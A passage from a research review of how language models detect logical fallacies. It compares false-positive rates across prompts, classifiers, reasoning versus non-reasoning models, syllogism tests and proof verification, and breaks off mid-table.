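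The researchers then added descriptions of each fallacy's typical patterns to the prompt, which improved every model. To produce these, they had Llama 3.3 70B explain why each training example was fallacious, and o4-mini condense the examples and explanations into a few patterns per class. One pattern is "Asserting P is true because it has not been disproven." Another describes an argument that answers a question about X by talking about Y.

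| Model | Extended reasoning | Names only | With patterns | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Yes | 61.7% | 72.2% | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | Yes | 62.7% | 70.5% | 7.8 |
| GPT-4o | No | 62.7% | 73.2% | 10.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | No | 57.8% | 63.5% | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 55.8% | 64.5% | 8.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 60.5% | 68.5% | 8.0 |

GPT-4o gained as much as o4-mini and more than R1, so the patterns are evidently useful without extended reasoning. The paper's conclusion that reasoning models were "consistently superior" in every configuration doesn't match these results. A reasoning model, o4-mini, did get the highest score, 74.2%, when it also saw similar examples with explanations, but GPT-4o's best score was 73.5%.

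Showing R1 one randomly chosen example of each fallacy lowered its accuracy to 58.5%, and adding a written explanation to each example lowered it further, to 45.7%. The same examples and explanations raised o4-mini's accuracy to 65.2% and barely affected the non-reasoning models, so R1's drop does not reflect a general weakness of reasoning models.

Part of the difficulty is that fallacy names overlap. When o4-mini had to pick the five patterns closest to each argument, its first choice belonged to the right class 66.7% of the time, and one of its first two did 75.1% of the time. In one example, a doctor defends a treatment by saying that it is standard practice in the department and has had good results. The official label is irrelevant authority, but o4-mini's first choice was an appeal to popularity, which is also reasonable. When the text supports two labels, more reasoning can't reliably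 recover the official one.

LOGIC has no texts without fallacies, so these results don't measure false positives. The study's second dataset, of Reddit comments, includes a "No Fallacy" class that could have allowed a direct comparison, but Papadopulos and colleagues dropped it and kept only the five fallacies that overlap with LOGIC. They also ran only o4-mini on this dataset, so reasoning and non-reasoning models can't be compared on it. The model's accuracy was 82.8% without patterns and 84.7% with them.

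### Telling models which steps to take

If working through an argument helps, prescribing the steps might help any model. *Follow My Lead* (Wang, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a much longer list of 232 fallacies, with one example of each. In the baseline condition, a model read descriptions of all 232 and picked the best match. In the stepwise condition, the model received each description as a series of yes/no questions with the expected answers. It was supposed to work through the questions and return the first fallacy for which every answer matched.

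Another condition added a graph linking fallacies that models often confuse. For example, the graph links accent fallacy, which changes a statement's meaning by stressing a particular word, to contextomy, which changes it by removing the context. After finding an initial match, the model had to check the fallacies linked to that match before answering.

| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
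|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions only | 42.2% | 44.0% | 43.5% |
| Yes/no steps | 55.2% | 36.6% | 39.2% |
| Yes/no steps and graph | 62.9% | 47.8% | 52.2% |

The steps alone helped Claude but hurt the other two models. This may be because the models had to return the first match, so one lenient answer early in the list of 232 fallacies could end the search before the right entry. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that Claude follows instructions better and is less biased towards a few fallacies.

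Adding the graph helped all three models, but the gain is probably inflated because the researchers built the graph from errors models made in the baseline condition, then tested it on the same 232 statements. The graph may have helped partly by pointing models towards the answers to questions they had already got wrong.

The study also tested o4-mini in the two stepwise conditions, and its results were nearly identical to GPT-4o's. A reasoning model again had no visible advantage over a non-reasoning model from the same company, even though this task seems to call for careful checking. But it isn't clear how much checking any of the models did. They often failed to follow the full procedure, and asking a model the questions in separate queries raised accuracy from about 55% to 67% on a subset of 27 examples.

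Papadopulos and colleagues tried a shorter procedure on LOGIC, in which the model writes out the argument's logical form, matches it to a pattern and then names the fallacy. Compared with only including the patterns in the prompt, this lowered o4-mini's score by 6.8 points and R1's by 8.3, but GPT-4o's by only 2.3. Perhaps prescribed steps interfere with the reasoning that a reasoning model would do by itself. The models also skipped steps. For "People nowadays only vote with their emotions instead of their brains", o4-mini wrote the form "All A only do B instead of C", then matched it to a pattern about generalising from a small sample, although the two aren't similar. Its label, hasty generalisation, was still correct.

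A simple instruction to think step by step can also lower scores. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) averaged performance on five argument-reasoning tasks, including naming the fallacies in LOGIC. The instruction reduced GPT-4.1's average F1 from 0.556 to 0.465 and Llama 3.3 70B's from 0.524 to 0.396. Qwen3-32B fell from 0.484 to 0.358, but it left its reasoning unfinished on 78% of the texts, so its score is weak evidence of how good its reasoning is. Mistral's 22-billion-parameter model improved from 0.345 to 0.430. Because the average includes other tasks, such as choosing the assumption that connects a reason to a claim, the effect on naming alone could differ.

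### When a fallacy is guaranteed

Even if extended reasoning made models much better at naming fallacies, that would not show that it improves detection. Suppose two models are equally good at telling one fallacy from another. Model A always names a fallacy, and it names the right one in 70 of 100 fallacious texts. Model B can also label a text sound. It mislabels 10 of the same 100 texts as sound and names the right fallacy in 70% of the other 90, so it gets 63 right. Model A scores higher on this naming test, but it would flag every sound text as fallacious, whereas Model B might pass some of them.

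When every test item contains a fallacy, a model isn't penalised for always finding one. This tendency can even help, because a model that never considers that an argument might be sound can spend all its effort on choosing between fallacy names. SmartyPat's ranked score penalises finding too many fallacies, but it doesn't test whether a model can find none.

DeepSeek's R1 identified slightly more of the correct fallacy labels in the jokes than V3 did, but it also flagged far more of the sound sentences as fallacious. Someone choosing between the two to check an essay would pick R1 from the naming results alone and miss its higher rate of false positives.

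The wording of the task can also change which sound texts a model flags. Singh and colleagues tested three models on the ordinary non-fallacious comments and on their hard negatives. When asked to name a specific fallacy type or answer "none", Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged 53.9% of the ordinary comments and 66.6% of the hard negatives. When asked only whether the text was fallacious, it flagged hard negatives 33 percentage points less often than ordinary comments. Claude Sonnet 5 showed a smaller reversal. Qwen3.6-27B went from almost no difference to flagging hard negatives 26 points less often.

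Singh and colleagues' explanation is that a model asked to name a fallacy has to commit to a specific type. A vague or badly supported comment may seem faulty but match no fallacy on the list, so the model flags it only when no name is required. A sound appeal to an expert does resemble a fallacy on the list, so a model that has to name a type may label it as one. None of the three models wrote out any reasoning in this experiment, so extended reasoning can't explain the false positives here.

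## False positives without extended reasoning: prompts and surface cues

Non-reasoning models also flag many sound arguments as fallacious, and the number depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. Singh, whose hard-negative study is described above, gave two of Meta's Llama models the same 300 arguments under three prompts. Neither model wrote out any reasoning before answering. The larger model flagged 19% of the sound arguments under one prompt and 74% under another.

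### Three prompts, the same arguments

Half of the arguments are sound and half are fallacious. Most are lightly paraphrased from Reddit threads posted between 2023 and 2025, and the rest come from educational sites. About 60% of the sound arguments are hard negatives, meaning that they resemble fallacies. In one, the writer decides to go to the gym more often because several studies have found that exercise is good for the heart.

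The three prompts were:

- **Optimised:** classify the argument as VALID ("logically sound reasoning") or FALLACY ("contains flawed reasoning or a logical error").
- **Four examples:** read two sound and two fallacious arguments with their correct answers, then say whether the new one has a fallacy.
- **Plain question:** "Does this argument have a logical fallacy?", answered yes or no.

| Prompt | Model | False-positive rate | Recall | F1 |
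|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Llama 3.1 8B | 9.3% | 98.0% | 0.945 |
| Optimised | Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7% | 98.7% | 0.908 |
| Four examples | Llama 3.1 8B | 20.7% | 98.7% | 0.900 |
| Four examples | Llama 3.3 70B | 34.0% | 99.3% | 0.851 |
| Plain question | Llama 3.1 8B | 54.0% | 98.7% | 0.781 |
| Plain question | Llama 3.3 70B | 74.0% | 100% | 0.730 |

Both models caught nearly every fallacy whichever prompt they received, so the plain question left almost no room to catch more. With it, the 70B model flagged 83 more sound arguments and caught two more fallacies than with the optimised prompt. The model's F1 with the plain question was 0.73, not far above the 0.67 it would get by flagging everything.

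The plain question raised the false-positive rate by 45 points for the smaller model and 55 for the larger one. The largest gap Xu and colleagues found between paired models was about 21 points, between DeepSeek's R1 and V3. The two studies used different texts and models, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but a change of wording can evidently affect the false-positive rate by more than the biggest difference anyone has attributed to extended reasoning on SmartyPat-Bench. Wording can also change the measured gap between two models. The two Llama models were 9 points apart under the optimised prompt and 20 under the plain question, so a comparison that uses only one prompt may partly measure how each model reacts to that prompt.

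The 70B model's results fit a change of threshold alone. Its d′ under the optimised prompt was about 3.1. With that sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 74%, it should have missed almost no fallacies, and it missed none. The 8B model's d′ fell from about 3.4 to 2.1, which looks like a loss of sensitivity, but the calculation depends on the two fallacies it missed under the plain question. If those two texts had doubtful labels, the 8B model's results would also fit a threshold change.

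### Why the plain question does so badly

The SmartyPat prompt told models that the sentences had errors. The plain question doesn't suggest this, but it produced even higher false-positive rates on these harder texts, so neutral wording is not enough to prevent over-flagging.

Singh suggests, but doesn't test, that the models have a "safety-first" bias and flag confident reasoning unless told otherwise. In preliminary tests, the question "Is this argument valid or does it contain a logical fallacy?" did about as badly as the yes/no question, even though it offers both answers evenly. This is evidence against the idea that the yes/no format causes false positives by hinting at a fallacy. The main difference between the evenly worded question and the optimised prompt is that the latter briefly defines each label. Perhaps the definitions led the models to look for an actual flaw, while the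 word "valid" alone suggested the logician's strict standard, which most everyday arguments fail. Testing this would require adding or removing the definitions without changing the rest of the prompt.

Whatever the reason, the fix is easy to apply. The optimised prompt is only a few lines long and anyone could paste it in, despite the paper's warning that ordinary users can't be expected to write "multi-paragraph instructions".

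The four-example prompt may itself have encouraged some false positives. One of its two fallacious examples is "You can't trust his opinion on climate change because he's not a scientist", which the prompt labels a personal attack. But whether a speaker is an expert is one of Walton's critical questions for arguments from expert opinion, so it is often fair to ask. A model that followed this example would flag reasonable doubts about a source as fallacious.

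### Surface cues and argument patterns

A surface cue is a feature of the wording that tends to accompany fallacies in the training data but does not itself make an argument fallacious. If most training comments containing "doctors say" are bad appeals to authority, a model can score well on that data by flagging the phrase.

Singh looked for this in DeBERTa, a smaller classifier, after training it on CoCoLoFa, a set of 7,706 comments on news articles. It had an F1 of 0.862 on CoCoLoFa's test comments. On the 300 new arguments, it flagged 64.0% of the sound ones and only 84.0% of the fallacious ones. Unlike the Llama models, it was bad at telling the two groups apart, with a d′ of about 0.6. It flagged the argument about exercise and the gym, and Singh attributes this to the words "studies" and "therefore".

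That attribution is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Removing the two words and checking whether the verdict changed would test it directly. The paper also doesn't report separate false-positive rates for the hard negatives and the other sound arguments, which would show how much the suspicious wording raised the rate.

Singh and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, though of argument patterns rather than single words. For each fallacious comment, they had a language model write two new arguments on the same topic. The first was a hard negative, which used the fallacy's scheme properly. The second used a different scheme. For example, where the original comment appealed to an expert, the second argument generalised from a large body of measurements.

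The classifier labelled arguments of the second kind with the fallacy that matches their new scheme 85.9% of the time, and with the original comment's fallacy only 0.4% of the time. A classifier that reacted to the topic or to machine-written prose would have treated both kinds alike. This one had learned to recognise appeals to authority and generalisations, but not to judge whether they were good ones. Annotators confirmed only 77.5% of a sample of the second kind as sound, so some of the flags were probably correct, but this doesn't affect the finding about which label it chose.

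The distinction between words and patterns is not sharp, because appeals to experts tend to use the same few phrases. For appeal to nature, the researchers suspect that the word "natural" itself is a cue.

The effect also appears in text not generated for the study. Among comments that earlier benchmarks had labeled non-fallacious, annotators found 13 sound arguments that share a scheme with a fallacy, and the classifier flagged 7 of them (54%). It flagged 19% of the other arguments and 6% of the texts that weren't arguments. Thirteen is a small sample, but the rates fall in the order one would expect if resemblance to a fallacy causes false positives.

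In August 2026, the researchers ran three language models without reasoning, and all three showed the same tendency to label an argument by its scheme. When it had to name a fallacy or answer "none", even Claude Sonnet 5, the most capable of the three, flagged 24.1% of ordinary non-fallacious comments and 37.6% of the hard negatives as fallacious.

### Training on near-identical pairs

One remedy for a model that relies on wording is to train it on examples where the wording doesn't help. Singh used GPT-4 to write 703 pairs of arguments that share a topic, tone and most of their words, but only one argument in each pair is fallacious. In one pair, the sound argument is "He hasn't eaten in 12 hours, so he is probably hungry." The fallacious one starts the same way but ends "so he must be a terrible guitar player." A model that treats the word "so" as a sign of a fallacy will wrongly flag the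 sound argument too.

Singh then retrained the DeBERTa classifier on CoCoLoFa with these pairs added.

| Training data | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CoCoLoFa only | 64.0% | 84.0% |
| CoCoLoFa and the pairs | 36.0% | 100% |
| CoCoLoFa and three copies of the pairs | 26.7% | 95.3% |

Adding one copy of the pairs lowered the false-positive rate and raised recall. A change of threshold alone can't do both, so the classifier had become better at separating sound arguments from fallacious ones. Going from one copy to three looks more like a threshold change, since it removed 14 false positives but added 7 misses. On CoCoLoFa's own test comments, the final classifier's F1 was 0.866, only 0.004 higher than before, so that benchmark alone would have shown almost no improvement.

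The classifier may also learn a new cue from the pairs. In both pairs that the paper prints in full, the fallacious argument contains the word "must" and the sound one doesn't. If this is common among the 703 pairs, part of the gain could come from the classifier learning to associate "must" with fallacies. That would help on Reddit arguments only as long as overconfident people there use the word too.

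The retrained classifier still flagged 40 of the 150 sound arguments. These included reasonable concerns about who had funded a piece of research, which it treated as personal attacks. It also missed some fallacies, including an appeal to pity that begins "Think of the poor children who will suffer". The 8B Llama model with the optimised prompt made fewer errors of both kinds. The classifier has the advantage of taking no prompt, so a badly worded question can't affect it.

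These results come from a small test set that the author helped to build. Only 150 of its arguments are sound, so the 26.7% has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. The figure is also probably a little optimistic, because Singh chose three copies of the pairs after comparing results on the same 300 arguments. Each version of the classifier was trained with only one random seed, and another seed would give somewhat different rates. These limitations probably don't explain the 37-point drop, but the gap between one copy and three is less certain.

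The fallacious half may also be unusually easy. The authors found Reddit posts through searches such as "is this a fallacy?" and kept those with clear errors, which would help explain why recall was so high. On subtler fallacies, a prompt that reduces false positives might cause more missed fallacies than it did here.

### A harder test from 2026

Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026) provides a check using different data. In this shared task, every sound argument resembles a fallacy. The arguments come from Reddit comments, and teams could use either of two versions. The base version adds context from the thread. The enhanced version was rewritten further, with knowledge of the correct labels, to make the fallacy or scheme clearer.

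The table below shows selected results that Touché (2026) published in July. The false-positive rates are 100% minus the share of sound arguments that each system passed.

| System | Version | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' language-model baseline | Base | 77.1% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | Base | 17.8% | 65.2% |
| "LLM court", the top-ranked entry | Base | 16.9% | 78.3% |
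| Organisers' language-model baseline | Enhanced | 87.3% | 93.9% |
| Word-frequency classifier | Enhanced | 11.9% | 88.7% |

On the base version, the baseline flagged sound and fallacious arguments equally often, so its verdicts didn't distinguish between them. Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model from Google, flagged far fewer sound arguments but also missed a third of the fallacies. The results don't identify the baseline's model or which systems reasoned before answering, so they can't show whether reasoning helped.

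In the last row, a classifier based only on how often words appear did better on the enhanced version than any system did on the base version. The rewriting must have added surface cues in the wording that reveal the label. It can also make sound arguments look worse. Singh and colleagues' CoCoLoFa classifier flagged 26.2% of the sound arguments in the base version and 36.6% in the enhanced one.

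### When people disagree about the label

Two annotators independently labeled 60 of Singh's 300 arguments and agreed on 88.3% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.77). One argument they disagreed on was "Sally doesn't believe in God, so she must be an atheist." One annotator called it a false dilemma because Sally might be agnostic. The other considered it true by definition, since a common meaning of "atheist" is someone who doesn't believe in God. It's hard to call a model's flagging of this sentence overanalysis, because the right label depends on which meaning of "atheist" is used.

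The annotators also disagreed about an appeal to think of the poor families being torn apart, which one saw as a legitimate moral point and the other as an appeal to pity. A very similar appeal about poor children counted as one of the classifier's misses.

Singh suggests that many of the remaining false positives may be ambiguous cases like these. That could be true of the 26.7% rate, but the paper doesn't check whether the classifier erred on the same texts the annotators disagreed about. Ambiguity can't explain the effect of the prompts, because the false-positive rate rose from 18.7% to 74.0% while the labels stayed the same.

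Some disagreements about whether a passage is fallacious depend on what the reader knows. Helwe and colleagues give the example "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!", which one reader may take as a sensible warning and another, who knows that the virus rarely spreads from surfaces, as an appeal to fear. Their benchmark therefore allows several correct labels for a passage. "No fallacy" can be one of them, and a detector then isn't penalized for reporting no fallacy. When Helwe and colleagues scored their four volunteers against one another, the average F1 for whether a passage was fallacious was between 0.62 and 0.70, lower than the volunteers' 0.75 against the benchmark's more permissive labels.

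Discussion doesn't remove all of this disagreement. *FadeIT at EVALITA 2026* (Ramponi and Tonelli, 2026) describes a shared task on Italian social media posts, which may contain any of twenty fallacies or none. Two experts labelled the posts over five rounds, meeting after each to correct slips, and the organisers kept both sets of labels as equally valid. One post reports an American study that found a virus mutation spreads four times faster. Both experts marked vagueness and an appeal to authority, but one added hasty generalisation and evading the burden of proof, while the other added doubt.

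Even with two sets of labels to match, some language models over-reported. The entry with the highest recall had a language model write an analysis of each possible fallacy before scoring how likely it was. It found 68% of the experts' labels, but only 28% of the labels it gave were correct. The winning entry, a smaller classifier trained on the task, had a recall of 60% and a precision of 53%. An entry that gave an OpenAI model similar posts as examples under-reported instead, with a recall of 45% and a precision of 55%. These figures count labels rather than posts, so they don't give a false-positive rate for posts without fallacies.

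### When nobody asks about fallacies

All the tests so far ask the model to look for a fallacy. In *Beyond Detection*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models without that request. They built 1,260 short scenarios in Chinese in which one person uses a fallacy to persuade another in conversation. The model plays the person being persuaded and replies. An interviewer playing a trusted friend then asks whether the model would go along with the other person and why, in case the model noticed the flaw but was too polite to mention it. GPT-4-Turbo judged whether each response showed awareness of the fallacy, and its judgements agreed well with human raters' (kappa of 0.83).

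| Model | Flagged the fallacy when asked | Noticed it in its reply | Noticed it in its reply or the interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 70% | 12% | 21% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 94% | 19% | 27% |
| GLM-4 | 59% | 14% | 32% |
| Llama 3 70B | 86% | 29% | 38% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 93% | 36% | 53% |

Niu and colleagues conclude that models can detect fallacies but often fail to notice them in conversation. Asking "is there a fallacy here?" clearly makes a large difference. But the question both directs the model's attention to the reasoning, which would improve sensitivity, and suggests that the reasoning may be flawed, which would lower the threshold for reporting a fallacy.

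The study can't separate these effects. Its F1 scores for detection match those for a test set in which every text contains a fallacy, and on such a set a model that always answered yes would score 100%. Given the Llama results above, a model that flags 94% of fallacious conversations may not accept most sound ones.

Some of the labels are also strict. In one scenario, a manager proposes giving the most complex problems to the most experienced staff because they handled such problems more efficiently on earlier projects. The benchmark labels this a faulty generalisation. The argument is fallible but reasonable, like the earlier example of the late bus. A model that agrees with the manager may have judged the argument correctly.

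Changing the model's role had a similar effect to asking it a direct question. When Niu and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo a "critical" personality, it identified the fallacy in 52% of its replies, up from 19%. With a "submissive" personality, it did so in 3%. The scenarios never include a sound argument, so the study could not measure how often the critical version would wrongly label one as fallacious.

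The same gap in the evidence affects the study's one comparison of a reasoning model with a non-reasoning one. DeepSeek's R1 noticed the fallacy in 36% of its replies and V3 in 19%, a difference Niu and colleagues attribute to R1's training in reasoning. R1 may be better at spotting bad arguments, or it may simply find fault more readily, which would also explain why it flagged more of SmartyPat's harmless sentences than V3 did. Running the same conversations with sound arguments in place of the fallacies would help distinguish these explanations.

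## Arguments whose validity can be checked: syllogisms, formal logic and proofs

A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, built from words like "all", "some" and "no", and anyone who knows the rules can work out whether it is valid. In this section, a false positive is a valid argument that a model calls invalid, and recall is the share of invalid arguments that it calls invalid. A false positive on a syllogism is less likely than one on a Reddit comment to be only a disagreement between the model and the annotator. Models usually produce fewer false positives on syllogisms when they write out their reasoning, though one reasoning model called more than half of the valid ones invalid.

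### Belief bias

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2025) gives this example: all mammals walk, whales are mammals, therefore whales walk.

The argument "All mammals walk, whales are mammals, so whales walk" is valid because the conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. Its only mistake is the false first premise. But a judge who first notices that whales don't walk will be tempted to call the reasoning bad. Psychologists call this temptation belief bias and have documented it in people since the 1980s.

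Belief bias also makes invalid arguments look valid. "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, since plenty of things that need water aren't flowers, but its true conclusion makes the flaw easy to miss. The bias therefore causes both false positives and missed fallacies, whereas a lower threshold for calling an argument fallacious would produce more false positives but fewer missed fallacies.

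Any of this counts as an error only if the task is to judge validity. SmartyPat's list of fallacies includes "false premise", so a model would be right to flag the whale argument there.

### Syllogisms with and without written reasoning

Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models on 384 syllogisms, about 42% of them valid. The models either answered only "valid" or "invalid", or reasoned step by step first. The table shows results for four of the larger models, averaged over three prompt wordings. The recall figures combine results that the paper lists separately for believable and unbelievable conclusions.

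| Model | Written reasoning | False positives, believable conclusion | False positives, unbelievable conclusion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | No | 0% | 25% | 83% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 3% | 7% | 97% |
| Qwen3-14B | No | 5% | 38% | 94% |
| Qwen3-14B | Yes | 2% | 6% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | No | 4% | 11% | 87% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yes | 1% | 11% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 1% | 30% | 88% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Yes | 0% | 2% | 94% |

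When the models answered without reasoning, nearly all their false positives were on arguments with unbelievable conclusions, as belief bias predicts. Reasoning removed most of these false positives in three of the four models and also raised recall, so these models became better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones. Qwen3-14B's d′, a measure of this ability, rose from about 2.3 to 4.1. The fourth model, Qwen3-32B, rejected as many valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions as before, but it caught more invalid arguments.

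The researchers told the Qwen3 models to keep their thinking concise, so these results come from fairly short reasoning and don't show what happens when a model reasons at great length. Step-by-step prompting doesn't always remove the bias. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often wrote logical-looking steps that justified whatever verdict the content suggested.

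### A reasoning model that rejected most valid syllogisms

Poddar and colleagues gave 14 models 160 syllogisms, 76 of them valid, and asked whether each was "correct" or "incorrect". The rates below, for five of the models, are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

| Model | Reasoning model | False-positive rate | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | Yes | 57% | 99.7% |
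| Qwen3-Next 80B Instruct | No | 11% | 71% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Yes | 1% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 1% | 100% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 53% | 91% |

Qwen's Thinking model rejected most of the valid syllogisms, and its false positive rate was 46 points higher than the Instruct model's. That gap is more than twice the one between DeepSeek's R1 and V3 on SmartyPat-Bench. But the Thinking model also caught nearly every invalid syllogism, and it separated valid from invalid arguments better than the Instruct model did (d′ of about 2.6 against 1.8). It produced so many false positives because its threshold for calling an argument invalid was very low.

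Belief bias doesn't seem to be the cause. Poddar and colleagues measure it as a model's accuracy where logic and belief agree minus its accuracy where they conflict, and Qwen3-Next Thinking had a gap of 28 points. But half the syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs", and the researchers group these with the unbelievable ones. By their counts, that group includes 58 of the 76 valid syllogisms. A model that rejected every argument would therefore have a gap of 52 points. If Qwen3-Next Thinking rejected 57% of valid syllogisms regardless of content, its gap would be about 30 points, close to the 28 it had.

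The paper doesn't explain why this model rejected so many arguments. It may often have failed to finish its answers, as Qwen3-32B did in the *ArgBench* tests. When Poddar and colleagues sampled several answers to a question, their procedure recorded "invalid" unless "valid" had more votes, so unfinished answers could have counted as rejections. Two reasoning models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, avoided rejecting too many arguments, but Llama 3.3 70B, a non-reasoning model, did not.

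The 2026 shared task on syllogisms at SemEval, an annual set of competitions for language software, asked systems to judge validity regardless of whether the content was plausible. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in which a small reasoning model, Qwen3 4B Thinking, translated each sentence into a logical formula and a theorem prover then checked whether the conclusion followed. This method got 95.8% of the practice syllogisms right, against 84.2% when the same model judged the arguments itself. When the model received the formulas and did the prover's job, it got 79.2% right. The model evidently had more trouble checking the logic than understanding the sentences.

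By the end of the competition, belief bias had become hard to detect. The English test had only 191 syllogisms, so even an unbiased system would show some difference between plausible and implausible ones by chance. Kartáč and colleagues simulated such systems and found that only four entries showed a larger difference than chance would produce.

### Fallacies that models commit themselves

In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), the models had to draw their own conclusions. The study builds on a psychological theory of why people make certain mistakes and illustrates the theory with a card game. In the game, either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. The question is whether it follows that Mary has an ace.

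The conclusion doesn't follow, because the half about John could be the true one and Sally could still have a king. Yet about 60% of people say it does. According to the theory, people drop the half about John too early because Sally's king matches the half about Mary.

Richardson and colleagues turned the theory into a program that generated 383 problems for which the theory predicts a fallacious answer. They placed the problems in invented settings, such as an alchemist's laboratory, and asked 38 models what, if anything, followed. Other software checked whether each answer was logically correct and, if not, whether it was the mistake the theory predicted.

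The models gave logically correct answers 40.6% of the time on average. Models with higher ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, were no more accurate (r = 0.004). A larger share of the higher-rated models' errors matched the human mistakes, although the correlation was moderate (ρ = 0.36), and the study found no significant trend in the total number of such mistakes. Presenting the premises in reverse order often prevented the fallacy, as it does in people. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it turned half of the fallacious answers into correct ones.

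The models committed these fallacies themselves. None had to judge another person's argument, so the study provides no false-positive rate and no direct evidence about fallacies that models wrongly allege. A model that finds the card-game inference convincing would presumably also accept it from someone else, and so miss a fallacy.

### Rejecting correct proofs

A mathematical proof resembles a long written argument more than a syllogism does, because it skips steps and relies on the reader's knowledge. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, tested how well models check such proofs, using 21 AI-written proofs of research-level results, 11 valid and 10 flawed. The table gives averages over three runs of each method.

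| Method | Valid proofs rejected (of 11) | Flawed proofs caught (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, whole proof at once | 2.67 | 7.67 |
| Codex 5.4, whole proof, told to be strict | 3.67 | 8 |
| Codex 5.4, one sentence at a time | 2 | 9 |
| Sun's agent, writing out each step in detail | 3 | 10 |

All four methods rejected between 18% and 33% of the valid proofs. Sun's agent caught every flawed proof and rejected about as many valid ones as GPT-5.4 did, so its extra detail improved detection without clearly adding false positives. But the test used so few proofs that the methods differ by only one or two. Every method used a high reasoning setting, so the test can't show whether the models would have rejected fewer valid proofs with less reasoning.

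Sun also reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 proofs correctly when told to "find any flaws or nontrivial gaps". Like the SmartyPat prompt, this wording encourages a model to find fault, but Gemini produced no false positives. Sun suspects that Gemini had already seen public discussions of these proofs, so the result is weak evidence that such wording is harmless.

Checking a proof step by step can produce false positives even if the judge is reliable on each step. Suppose a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly rejecting each correct step, independently of the others, and rejects a proof if it rejects any step. It would then reject a correct 20-step proof 33% of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰). *LemmaBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level mathematics, used this any-step rule in one experiment and found that the judge tended to reject proofs over imprecisions people would consider insignificant.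 Sun's agent reduces this risk by re-examining each suspected flaw before rejecting the proof.

Models also accept bad proofs. When *LemmaBench*'s judges assessed whole proofs, human experts agreed with only 67% to 83% of the acceptances. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025), GPT-5 on its high thinking setting accepted 7 of 48 flawed proofs of two hard olympiad problems. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small models as judges, 60% to 65% of the errors made by the three best judges were acceptances of wrong answers. They also sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition problems because the notation or derivation was unusual. So models that check mathematics do not all err mainly by rejecting correct work.

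### When the reference answer is wrong

Even formal tests can have faulty answer keys. Kartáč and colleagues examined 21 practice syllogisms that their system had apparently got wrong and found that 10 were mislabeled. The dataset labeled one of them invalid even though its conclusion, that there are no birds that aren't flightless, follows from its premises, that every animal is flightless and every bird is an animal. The system accepted the argument and was marked wrong for missing a fallacy. A model that rejected it out of belief bias would have been marked correct, so wrong labels can hide false positives as well as create them.

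Another nine cases depended on how one reads the sentences or which rules of logic apply. One argument concludes that some roses are not plants from the premises that "it is not true that any flower is a plant" and that all roses are flowers. If the first premise means that no flower is a plant, the conclusion follows (assuming that roses exist). The system took it to mean only that not every flower is a plant, in which case the roses might all be plants. The organisers had used the other reading, so they counted the system's rejection of the argument as a false positive. Only 2 of the 21 errors were clearly the system's fault.

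Some of the valid proofs that Sun's agent rejected raise a similar problem. Two proofs of the same result divide by numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. The stated conditions allow these numbers to be zero, which would make the division impossible, but specialists assume they are positive. The agent objected that this assumption was never stated. A student might need the missing condition, even though a specialist would find the objection tiresome. Sun counts the objection as a false positive and calls such objections "pedantic hyper-rigor", but acknowledges that they expose real ambiguities in the benchmark.

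The question itself can also be wrong. One problem in *QEDBENCH* (2026), a test of how models grade university-level proofs, required a proof of an "if and only if" statement that is false in one direction. Some solvers gave a counterexample, and the model judges marked them down for it. Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview deducted a tenth of the marks even though it rated the solver's insight as better than the question. On another false statement, the judges rewarded solvers that had made up a proof. In both cases the judges followed the task they had been given, as models may have done with SmartyPat's prompt.

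### Reasonable arguments that aren't valid

A formal test sets the standard for judging an argument in advance, whereas a critic of everyday arguments has to choose one. A model that judged validity perfectly but treated every invalid argument as a fallacy would flag the late-bus argument and most appeals to experts. Syllogisms also don't test whether a model can supply an unstated premise or knows that the person quoted on ice sheets is a glaciologist and not a talk-show host.

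*Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) looked at inferences on which formal logic and everyday judgement disagree. Most people would infer from "You may have cake or fruit" that you may have cake, but standard logic doesn't allow this. Conversely, standard logic allows the inference from "You are obliged to tell the truth" to "You are obliged to tell the truth or lie", which sounds absurd.

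The researchers asked the models whether each conclusion followed, without saying which standard to use. They instructed the non-reasoning models to reason step by step. The Qwen models below share a base model, as do the OLMo models, so comparisons within each family are fairly close.

| Model | Reasoning model | Accepted reasonable but invalid inferences | Rejected valid but absurd inferences |
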